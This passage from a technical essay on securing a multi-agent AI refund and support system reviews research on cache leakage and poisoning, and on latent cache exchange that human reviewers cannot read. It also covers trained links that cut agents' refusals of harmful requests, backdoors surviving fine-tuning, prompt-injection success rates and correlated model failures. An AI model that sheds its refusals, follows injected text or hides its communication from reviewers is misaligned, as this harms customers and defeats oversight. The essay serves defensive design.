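*Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) summarises studies in which such timing differences leaked prompts between customers of the same service. Other studies reconstructed prompts from direct access to a cache, or poisoned and swapped cached blocks so that the model worked from the wrong content. *LCGuard* (2026) explains that reconstruction is possible because the stored numbers correspond closely to the input tokens. The shop should therefore protect the cache of a customer's email as carefully as the email itself.

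A cache also may not stay on one machine. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) describes serving systems that use different processors to read a prompt and write an answer, or that manage cache storage separately from computation.

The timing leak matters little between the shop's own components, because an attacker in Support would learn little by guessing the standard instructions in Refunds. It matters more if the shop adds a component from an outside supplier, or if the model provider lets different companies' requests share a cache. The shop should ask the provider whether it separates caches by customer and how long it keeps them.

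### Agents that exchange caches

Some researchers now have agents send each other the cache instead of text. Sending text is slow because one agent has to generate it one token at a time and the next has to process it all again.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, in which all agents run on the same model. At each step, an agent feeds the model's internal result, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input, whereas an ordinary language model chooses a token and feeds that back. After up to 80 steps, the program places the agent's key-value cache in front of the next agent's cache. Only the last agent writes text. On nine benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and programming, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than the single agents and text-based teams it was compared with. It also produced 71–84% fewer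 output tokens and ran about four times as fast.

*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for what agent *i* passes on in this kind of chain:

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ,prefill ⊕ Mᵢ,reasoning

Here Mᵢ₋₁ is the cache inherited from earlier agents, Mᵢ,prefill comes from what the agent reads, Mᵢ,reasoning comes from its internal steps, and ⊕ joins them end to end. Since the formula removes nothing, the last agent receives a cached form of everything the others read. If the shop worked this way, Refunds would inherit all of an attacker's email from Support in cached form.

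Agents that run on different models can also share a cache. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, called a fuser, to convert one model's cache into a form that another can use. Average accuracy was about 3–5% higher than when the models exchanged text. In one test with two small models, answering a question took 0.45 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds using text.

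With this design, a reviewer can no longer read what one agent passed to another. Ordinary code can check that an order number has eight digits, and staff can read a log of refund requests, but neither check works on a cache. The shop's refund request can carry about 45 bits, while a single internal step in one of the smaller models that LatentMAS can use produces 1,024 numbers, or about 16,000 bits at 16 bits each. Not all of those bits carry useful information, but a filter has no simple way to identify which do. The reviewer can still see the text the agents were given, their tool calls and the final answer.

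Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested what these caches carry by swapping them. They gave the sender four pairs of invented words and asked the receiver a multiple-choice question that it could answer only from those pairs. With the right cache, a Qwen3-8B receiver answered every question correctly. With a cache about irrelevant pairs, it scored 23–25%, which is about chance. When it got the cache from a different question, about 64% of its answers matched the answer to that question. So a cache can transfer private facts, and a wrong cache can mislead the receiver.

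The same audit casts doubt on the benefits. On standard benchmarks, which the receiver could attempt alone, swapping in another question's cache changed accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points in the Qwen3 tests. In one set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, whereas using the wrong question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Much of the gain on those questions seems to come from receiving any well-formed cache. Cheng and colleagues also found no sign that the fuser released by Fu, Min and colleagues transferred facts about the particular question. A designer who replaces readable messages with caches might therefore get little real communication.

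Changing the channel between agents can also change how they behave. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, connected small models with trained links that translate one model's internal numbers into input for the next. They trained the links only on harmless tasks and did not change the models. They then scored each team's compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 100.

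| Team | Exchanging text | Using trained links |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Three agents in sequence | 3.2 | 31.7 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 |

In the two-agent team, the probability that an answer began with a refusal fell from 0.84 to 0.29. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded the links for completing tasks but not for preserving refusals. A reviewer who tested each agent separately would have missed the drop, because the agents themselves had not changed.

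Some proposed defences authenticate the caches that agents exchange. As in the forged-approval experiment, authentication can establish who sent something but not whether the content is safe. For now, the simplest protection is to keep using text or fixed fields at any boundary meant to contain damage. The shop is unlikely to adopt cache exchange by accident, because it requires access to a model's internals.

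### Two outages that crossed the boundaries

Sharing can also make separate components fail together. Google runs its cloud in regions, groups of data centres that should fail independently, but on 12 June 2025 customers around the world began to receive errors. Ventrata, whose checkout and payments were affected, reproduces Google's full account in its notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

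Google's Service Control program checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. Every region runs its own copy with its own database. On 29 May, Google began releasing a new quota check region by region. The gradual release revealed no problem, because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. That change arrived on 12 June with some fields left blank. Quotas apply worldwide, so the databases copied the change to every region within seconds. Each copy of Service Control read the blank fields, had no code to handle them, and crashed repeatedly.

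Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and disabled the faulty check everywhere within 40. But in one large region, the restarting programs overloaded their database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began, because the status page depended on the same infrastructure. In its first short report, Google (2025) listed dozens of affected products, including the service that manages customers' permissions. An enforcement point that relied on that service would have had to refuse legitimate actions or permit unchecked ones.

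Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). Its software used a file to estimate whether each visitor was a bot. The system rebuilt this file from a database query every few minutes and sent it to every machine. That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions, partly to make one user's bad query less likely to affect others. The change gave the query access to a second set of tables, and because the query didn't specify which set to use, it returned duplicate entries. The duplicates pushed the file past a limit of 200 entries. The proxy, the software that routes traffic, failed when it loaded the file, and this caused the outage.

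Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of the proxy at the time, but both versions read the file. The new version returned errors. The old one kept running and gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could turn away real people. The old version's failure is closer to what a misled component might do, because the software still responded in the right format. Storage and login services that depended on the proxy also failed. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the errors began.

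Less than three weeks later, a control flag in Cloudflare's global configuration system triggered another outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the outage affected 28% of applications for about 25 minutes.

Both companies released code gradually but sent data everywhere at once, Google because its quotas are global and Cloudflare because it has to respond quickly to new bots. The Cloudflare case also shows that it can be hard to identify everyone who can write to shared data. An inventory that listed only the query would have missed the engineers who altered its output by changing permissions.

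Backup equipment can have the same weakness. When a data centre in Google's UK region lost mains power in October 2026, its generators didn't start. Google Cloud (2026) explains that the main and standby controllers ran identical logic and relied on the same sensors. Those sensors detected voltage on a line that was disconnected for repairs, so neither controller started the generators. The failure also disrupted neighbouring zones, partly because some regional services depended on components in the zone that had lost power, and partly because redirected work overloaded the remaining zones.

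### Cells and staged rollout

The shop's components divide the work by task, so a bad file that all of them read can stop the whole shop. Engineers can limit this risk by also dividing the system by customer. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* defines a cell as an independent copy of the whole workload that serves some of the customers and shares no state with other cells. If ten cells divide the requests equally and one fails, 90% of requests are unaffected. The cells still share a router, which sends each request to the right cell, and a control plane, which creates cells and moves customers between them. AWS therefore recommends keeping the router as simple as possible.

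The shop could run five cells, each with its own four components, memory and limits file. Then a false note in one cell's memory wouldn't reach customers in the other four. But if each cell kept the $5,000 daily ceiling on refunds, the possible loss would rise to $25,000 a day. Ceilings of $1,000 would keep the total at $5,000, but a busy cell could run out while the others had money left. A single counter tracking refunds across all five cells would avoid both problems, but it would be another shared mechanism. The shop might reasonably accept that, because a counter is small enough to check thoroughly.

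Cells help with bad updates only if engineers release changes to one cell at a time and watch the results. After its outages, Cloudflare built Snapstone, which releases configuration changes in stages, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses changes that cause trouble. The company already released software this way. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and updates the copy for free customers first.

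If a new file is unreadable, Cloudflare's software now keeps using the last good one where possible. Otherwise, each service either "fails open" (continues without the file) or "fails closed" (stops). Google promised to make Service Control fail open. Failing open suits a quota check, but the shop's refund limits should fail closed, because a blank limit could otherwise allow refunds of any size. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that permissions also fail closed, since people soon notice when access is wrongly refused but may not notice when it is wrongly granted.

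Staged rollout can miss faults. Google's faulty code passed through every region because nothing triggered it during the rollout. An edit to a prompt might make Refunds pay out more without causing any errors, so the shop should monitor how much it refunds as well as whether its programs are running.

Within a cell, one customer's bad request can still stop service for everyone else. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes a way to reduce this effect by giving customers overlapping combinations of workers, such as servers. Suppose there are eight workers and each customer uses two. With four fixed pairs, a request that crashes both of its customer's workers stops service for a quarter of all customers. But eight workers can form 28 different pairs. If the shop spreads its customers evenly over all of them, the effect of the same request is much smaller:

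| Workers in common with the affected customer | Number of pairs | Share of customers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 4% | Lose service |
| One | 12 | 43% | Must retry on their other worker |
| None | 15 | 54% | Unaffected |

AWS uses the method in Route 53, its service for looking up internet addresses. Each customer domain gets four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations. The method depends on retries, so each refund request in the shop would need a fixed identifier to stop the second worker from paying it again.

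Shuffle sharding works less well against corrupted hidden state than against crashes. If an attacker poisons the memory of both workers in a pair, the poison can reach every customer who uses either one. That is 13 of the 28 pairs, or 46% of customers, compared with 25% under fixed pairs. The shop should therefore use shuffle sharding only for workers that keep no history, memory or cache between customers.

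## When every component runs on the same model

The shop could give each component its own memory, credentials and cells and still send every prompt to one learned model. That model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, could then cause all four components to fail. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this danger monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs or situations.

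Warnings about shared models often combine three separate claims:

- Components on the same weights make the same mistakes. If the model running Support takes "it came in pieces" to mean a parcel in several boxes, it will probably do the same when it checks Support's work.
- One input can mislead all of them. So can one backdoor, which is behaviour that someone hides in a model during training and that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.
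- One update changes all of them at once. If the provider's new version is more inclined to believe customers' stories, every component becomes more trusting on the same day.

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. For example, staying on an old version of the model postpones an update but keeps all the old mistakes.

Evans describes a similar dependence between bounded contexts, which he calls a shared kernel. Two teams agree to share a small part of their domain model and its code, and neither changes that part without consulting the other. Orders and Refunds might share the code that defines an order number and a sum of money. A model's weights resemble a shared kernel because every component depends on them and has to change with them. But programmers can read a kernel, which is small, while nobody can read the weights and list the behaviours that Refunds relies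 on. The provider, rather than the teams, also decides when to replace the weights.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers argued about shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, a majority will fail on about three inputs in a million.

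*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before running on a million more.

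Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 tests (calculated from the published test statistic). On two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds.

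Having a different teacher didn't prevent this, since the common faults turned up at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also note that they tested only one problem, and that voting may still help, though less than it would if versions failed independently. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

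### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. Each of 23 models in five agent products wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

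Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. Programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Programs from different products and in different languages had this fault. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different products, 87 failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs from the same product. Changing the product therefore helped only a little.

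Ron and colleagues then formed every group of three programs and took majority votes. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two sound programs outvote it. Without it, the average program failed about 173 tests. The worst groups still failed 419 tests, the same number on which programs within each language failed together, so voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the common one. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed any test, so choosing Codex would have worked better than voting.

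Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, examined a wider range of tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, independence predicts that they share

*F*₁*F*₂ / *T*

failures. Two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests, for example, should have about 1.2 failures in common. About two thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than this formula predicts, and the overlap grew on unusual inputs such as the largest permitted values.

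They also calculated how much voting would have improved reliability if failures were independent, and what share of that improvement it achieved. With five programs in each vote, the shares were:

| What the programs had in common or varied | All the same | At least two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting style | 42% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Model | 24% | 44% |

Changing the model made by far the largest difference, but even mixed groups got less than half of the possible benefit. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, solved 97% of the problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. Most of the models tested were small or are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The tasks were also unusually clear, with one correct behaviour each, while the shop's refund decisions leave more room for a shared misunderstanding.

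### What prompts, roles and fine-tuning change

The shop's components already differ in their prompts and roles. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested how much this variety helps. A sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all running on GPT-5.5, judged whether a text supported a claim, then read each other's arguments and judged again. Their errors were strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the expert, and the second round of arguments mostly repeated the first. Ji then had a program rewrite the prompts, but the panel got 49 of 120 test items wrong under every set the program tried.

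Ji concludes that agents with the same model and the same evidence can become stricter or more lenient by talking to each other, but can't gain independent evidence that way. A stricter prompt could still help the shop by making Refunds reject more fraudulent claims, though it would probably reject more honest ones too.

A separate reviewing agent has one clear advantage, even when it runs on the same model as the writer. It receives the draft as somebody else's text, so it may catch errors that the writer would miss. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models rarely corrected a false statement in their own reasoning but often corrected the same statement when the software labelled it as coming from a user or a tool.

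Fine-tuning means training a copy of a model further on chosen examples. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, differing only in random seed, had an error correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Fine-tuning the copies on different data might make their errors less correlated.

Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened others, left others intact and redirected some to different behaviour. A company that fine-tunes four copies of a poisoned model could therefore end up with four backdoors that respond differently to the same trigger.

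The following table applies these results to the three problems. The entries on updates follow from how providers supply models.

| Change | Same mistakes | One input or backdoor | One update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompt or role | Small reduction | May defeat an attack tuned to one prompt, but leaves a backdoor in place | No protection |
| Fine-tuned copy | Some reduction, depending on the training | Unpredictable | The copy keeps its weights until someone retrains or withdraws it |
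| Different provider's model | Larger reduction, with much overlap left | Removes a backdoor unless both models have it | Providers change their models at different times |

Attackers also have a reason to prefer widely used models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models this incentive mathematically. The reward for attacking one company's system stays the same however many others run on the same model, while the reward for compromising the model itself grows with their number. Above a certain number, attacking the model becomes the better choice, and the effort worth putting into it keeps rising. The argument is theoretical, but if it holds, the shop can't reduce this risk by dividing its agent, because the risk depends on how many other companies use the same model.

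### A model that reviews its own kind

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) considers software projects where one model writes the code, a second defends it and a third tries to break it, and all three come from the same family. A model tends to write flawed code when its training has made that code look normal, and the code will tend to look normal to a reviewer with the same training. The reviewer is therefore most likely to miss the flaws that the writer is most likely to produce.

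This is measurable. Ghanem proposes a ratio:

share of the writer's flaws that the reviewer misses / share of other flaws that the reviewer misses

The denominator must be the reviewer's miss rate on flaws that the writer didn't produce. If a reviewer misses 30% of its own model's flaws and 10% of flaws from other sources, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. The shop could apply the same test to refunds by comparing how often the reviewer misses wrong decisions by its own model with how often it misses past wrong decisions by the shop's clerks.

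Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has measured this effect across all three roles, but there is related evidence from models that grade answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a model used as a judge gives too much credit to less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself. This excess credit was often larger for models from the judge's own provider. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier work which found that most of a model's preference for its own output is legitimate, since models that write better also judge better. The preference does harm on the items the model gets wrong, which are the ones a review is supposed to catch.

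*Broken by Default* (2026) provides evidence against the strongest version of Ghanem's argument. When asked to look for security problems in 89 of their own programs, all of which a solver had proved vulnerable, models identified 70 as vulnerable. They evidently could recognise many flaws they had failed to avoid while writing. This makes a same-model review worth doing, but calculating Ghanem's ratio would also require the miss rate on flaws in programs the models didn't write.

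How much a model benefits from reviewing its own draft depends on how much checking it has already done. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), self-review helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7. The study's explanation is that Claude had probably checked more while writing, since it took 86 seconds per task and GPT-5.5 took 39.

In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of coding agents reduced security vulnerabilities by up to half. But among the programs the reviewing agents approved, some kinds of vulnerability became more common with each round, such as code that lets an attacker choose the web address a user is sent to. The agents missed the same kinds of vulnerability with several different models.

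A second agent on the same weights is therefore a reasonable way for the shop to catch some ordinary mistakes, though the gain is uncertain. In Yang and Shi's customer service tests, a team of agents running on one model made about as many wrongful database changes as a single agent. A second agent is also a poor defence against text written to mislead that model, because it has to read the text too.

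### The dispute over mixing models

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the writer may miss the same errors. Researchers disagree about how much it helps to use another company's model for the reviewer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger comparison, against about 13% for guessing, and 60% of the time in the smaller, against 33% for guessing. Coming from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points in the larger comparison and 2.2 in the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

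In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect of a common provider. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade that a simple response to mispricing would explain. The remainders were more strongly correlated for more capable pairs of models. But seven models form only 21 pairs, so the test could easily have missed a provider effect as small as the one in the larger study. Both studies found that capability matters, and they disagree mainly about whether a common provider has a modest additional effect.

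The programming results complicate this, because the stronger models in the tests by Nogueira and colleagues shared fewer failures with other models. Programming problems have many more possible wrong outputs than multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of the difference. A designer can't tell whether two models will fail together just from knowing that both are strong.

Ross and colleagues also give a formula for what remains when *N* agents act together. If each agent's unexplained behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation between agents is *r*, the variance of their average is

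(1 − *r*)σ² / *N* + *r*σ²

Adding agents shrinks the part of the variance divided by *N* but leaves *r*σ² unchanged. In their data, a single model had a variance of 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain no matter how many models were added. Mixing models could therefore remove at most about half of the variance.

The next experiment used simulated markets in which all the agents ran on the same model and traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, prices were closer to the true value when there were more agents. Then every agent received eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When agents did all the trading, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. This suggests that agreement can be dangerous when every agent reads the same false statement. No market mixed models, so the result doesn't show whether mixing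 them would have helped. If all the shop's components read the same false note about a customer, running them on different models may not help much.

Researchers who use panels of models as judges have found similar limits. A common estimate of how many independent votes *n* judges provide is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. For the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *r* was 0.39, which gives about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independence would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) still found only about two effective votes on its main measure. The panel improved when the researchers replaced some of the most accurate models, which largely repeated each other, with less accurate ones.

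The choice of model family still matters. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for products in online shops, used 21 combinations of prompts and models as judges. The correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel was more accurate than any single judge, although its 21 votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

Ghanem points out that one reason for the remaining overlap is that vendors train on much of the same public text and code, and they may build on the same base model or distill from the same teacher model. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models had broadly the same faults. Ghanem therefore wants teams to measure how independent each pair of models is, and to measure again after every model update.

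#### Difficulty and independence

Independence between models is hard to measure because the result depends on the baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two collections of answers that Kim, Garg and colleagues had used. When they added the difficulty of each question to the baseline, most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

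Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If all questions are equally hard, independence predicts that both are wrong on 4%. But suppose half of the questions are so easy that neither model fails, and on the other half each model independently fails 40% of the time. Each is still wrong on 20% overall, but both are wrong on 8%. A researcher who ignores difficulty would find twice the expected overlap, although neither model's errors influence the other's.

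Adding question difficulty to the baseline creates a different problem, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the excess correlation disappeared, since any question that all those models got wrong counted as hard. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

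The shop loses the same amount whatever causes the overlap. Knight and Leveson made the same point about programs in operation, where it matters that they fail on the same input but not why. But the cause affects the remedy. If Support misreads sarcastic complaints because of something peculiar to its model, a different model may help, but if every model misreads them, the shop should send such complaints to a person.

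#### A defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether uniform decisions are as bad as people assume. They write mainly about hiring, and argue that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. This is their answer to critics who fear that applicants rejected by a shared algorithm will be rejected by every employer. They also reject the objection that a single algorithm gives applicants too little control or makes the system too easy to game, because those considerations can count for or against a single algorithm. They accept that several algorithms can bring in more information, but note that one system could combine them and do at least as well.

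The argument about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs, but a shop has no fixed number of refunds. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the conclusion changes if employers hire everyone above a certain score. Refunds works this way because it pays every claim that passes its checks. An attacker who finds a message that the model always accepts can reuse it until the daily ceiling stops the payments.

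Their other observation does apply to the shop. Bias is easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions than when several do. Similarly, a team with four models has four sets of weaknesses to test and four series of updates to follow.

### When all must fail and when one is enough

Whether mixing models makes the shop safer depends on how many components have to fail before harm occurs. Suppose an attacker's message has a 10% chance of misleading any one component. The table compares components that always succeed or fail together with components that fail independently.

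| Condition for harm | They fail together | They fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two components fail | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two components fails | 10% | 19% |
| All of four components fail | 10% | 0.01% |
| Any one of four components fails | 10% | 34% |

The figures for two independent components are 0.1 × 0.1 and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9. Results for real models fall between the two columns, and a formula for common-cause failures can estimate where. Wherever they fall, using different models reduces the risk when an attacker has to mislead all of them and increases it when misleading one is enough, because the attacker has several different targets to try.

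*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) reports that, with seven agents on mixed models, attackers succeeded with probability 0.86 when any one agent could trigger an action, and 0.48 when at least half of the agents had to propose the same action independently. Both tests used the same attackers, injections and models. Even 0.48 is far too high for a system that pays out money.

Railway engineers have long used this principle. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish signalling system in which two programs ran side by side and the lights turned red whenever their results differed. A false green light required both programs to make the same mistake, but a mistake in either one could stop the trains.

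The shop could do the same with large refunds. A second component on another provider's model would examine the claim, and ordinary code would release the money only if both components approved. Disagreements would go to a clerk. The second component must judge the claim from the original evidence, since it would add little if it only read the first one's reasons. Both models would see the attacker's text, however, so the second component must be able only to answer yes or no.

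Using different models can, however, make disclosure of customers' addresses more likely. Support and Notices both handle personal data, and a leak from either is enough to cause harm. If the shop moves Notices to a different model, an attacker who can't mislead Support's model may still mislead the new one. To reduce this risk, it is better to run both services on whichever model resists attacks best.

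A model with weak safety training can be especially dangerous in a divided system. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found that some such models completed up to four times as many harmful tasks when specialised agents shared the work. Models with stronger safety training could recognise the harm from the fragment of the task they received. Models also differ greatly in how readily they pass on an attacker's instructions, so the shop should test a candidate in its intended role rather than rely on its general reputation.

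The same reasoning applies to outages. Suppose each of two providers is unavailable 0.1% of the time, independently. If Support needs one and Refunds needs the other, part of the service is down about 0.2% of the time, twice as often as with one provider. If every component can switch to the other provider, the service is down only when both providers are, about 0.0001% of the time. The shop gets this benefit only if it has tested its prompts on the backup model.

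### Protections that work whatever the model does

Some of the shop's protections would hold even if every component ran on the same poisoned model. The payment provider's identity check, the message filter and the daily limit on refunds don't use a learned model, so no prompt, trigger or model update can cause them to make an exception. Muruaga's tests assumed that the model always obeyed the attacker, so they measured this kind of protection.

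The shop can also check its code with tools that don't learn from examples. A static analyser inspects a program for known kinds of fault without running it, and a fuzzer feeds it many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A formal proof can establish that a program meets its specification, as the developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel have shown. Ghanem regards such methods as independent of the model for the faults they cover, but their coverage is limited. A fuzzer may miss a program that leaks data without crashing, and the seL4 proof depends on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

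None of these tools can show whether the specification is right. If the shop's rules allow a full refund for any parcel a customer describes as damaged, even a perfect enforcement point will approve a refund for every customer who lies. Ghanem therefore leaves people with authority over the specification, responsibility for the result and the power to stop the system.

A person's judgement can also come to depend on the model. A clerk who reads "damaged, approve" before opening the customer's photographs may adopt the model's error. Ghanem cites research in which people relied less on a machine when they had to form a judgement before seeing its answer. The shop can hide the recommendation until the clerk has entered a decision.

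The enforcement point may still depend on the model, because a coding agent may have written it. Instructions in an email won't change how the running code behaves, and neither will a provider's update to the model. But the code may contain the same mistake that the agents it controls make, just as programs from several coding agents contained the same mistake about circles. If the same model also writes the tests, they may repeat the mistake and pass. Someone who knows the shop's refund rules should therefore work out the expected results by hand for difficult cases, such as two partial refunds on one order, before any agent writes the code.

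## Calculating how far a fault can reach

A mistake in the enforcement point or in the learned model can affect every component at once. To estimate the cost, the shop's designers can estimate the loss from the worst thing each component could do, work out which components might fail together, and multiply each loss by its probability. The shop's figures below are invented, but a real business could use the same method with its own.

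### The worst loss before and after division

| Harm | Single agent | After division | Component that could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of the customer list | $300,000 | None | None on its own |
| False payments from the refund account | $200,000 | $5,000 | Refunds |
| Orders cancelled or misdirected | $20,000 | $20,000 | Orders |
| Wrong notices to customers | $10,000 | $10,000 | Notices |
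| Errors in support cases | $2,000 | $2,000 | Support |
| Total | $532,000 | $37,000 | |

After the division, the worst single fault costs the shop $20,000, and faults in all four components together can cost it $37,000. The refund figure falls because of the $5,000 daily ceiling, so it holds only if staff notice the theft within a day. After ten days the loss would be $50,000, and after forty the account would be empty. A misled Support can also reach part of the $5,000 by sending false requests that pass every check, but those payments count toward the same ceiling, so the totals don't change.

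No single component can leak the customer list, because none can both read it and send it. Support can read customers' records but can't send mail. Notices can send mail, but only from standard templates. Ordinary code fills in each address, so the learned model in Notices never handles the list.

Now suppose a manager finds the templates too stiff and lets Notices write its own replies, using free text from Support. If an attacker who is a customer with an address on file misled both components, Support could pass other customers' records to Notices, which could mail them to the attacker. The worst-case total rises from $37,000 to $337,000, although neither component can leak the records alone.

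For any set of components that fail together, the loss is

the sum of their separate losses + the extra losses that their combined powers make possible

A common fault therefore reaches everything that any component is permitted to do, plus whatever the components can do only in combination. A reviewer who checks the permission table one row at a time will miss what the combinations allow. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. Four components form 11 combinations of two or more, and eight form 247, so in a larger system reviewers can work faster by starting from each serious harm and asking which components would have to take part.

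The refund ceiling accounts for all $195,000 of the drop from $532,000 to $337,000, and the shop could have put that ceiling on its original agent. Dividing the agent therefore saves nothing if one fault misleads every component and free text can pass between Support and Notices.

### The chance of failing together

To decide how much to spend on preventing the worst cases, the shop also needs to know how likely they are. Suppose that each component has a probability *p* = 0.02 of being misled by an attacker or an error in any year, and that a misled component always causes as much damage as it can.

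Reliability engineers, who calculate how often equipment fails, have a simple way to handle shared causes called the beta-factor model. It assigns a share *b* of each component's failures (engineers usually write β) to causes that strike all the components at once. The remaining failures occur independently. The chance that two components both fail is then approximately

*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

The first term is the probability of a common-cause failure, and the second is the probability that two separate failures coincide. With *b* = 0.1, for example, the terms are 0.002 and 0.000324.

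The expected yearly loss, with free text allowed, is 2% of $37,000, which is $740, plus $300,000 times the chance that Support and Notices both fail:

| Share from common causes, *b* | Chance that both fail | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | $860 |
| 0.1 | 0.0023 | $1,437 |
| 0.5 | 0.0101 | $3,770 |
| 1 | 0.0200 | $6,740 |

The undivided agent's expected loss is 2% of $532,000, or $10,640. Putting the refund ceiling on that agent would reduce its expected loss to $6,740, which equals the divided shop's at *b* = 1. The division itself therefore saves about $5,300 a year if a tenth of failures have a common cause, and nothing if all of them do.

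Even at *b* = 0.1, the common cause accounts for most of the joint failures. It outweighs coincidence whenever *b* is larger than about *p*, which is 2% here. More reliable components have a lower *p*, so a smaller *b* is enough for the common cause to dominate.

Leaving the customer list aside, the average loss is $740 in every row, because a common cause changes which failures coincide but not how often each component fails. With *b* = 0, something goes wrong in about 7.8% of years, nearly always in just one component. Failures occur in only 2% of years with *b* = 1, but all four components then fail together. A shop with $30,000 in reserve should much prefer the first pattern.

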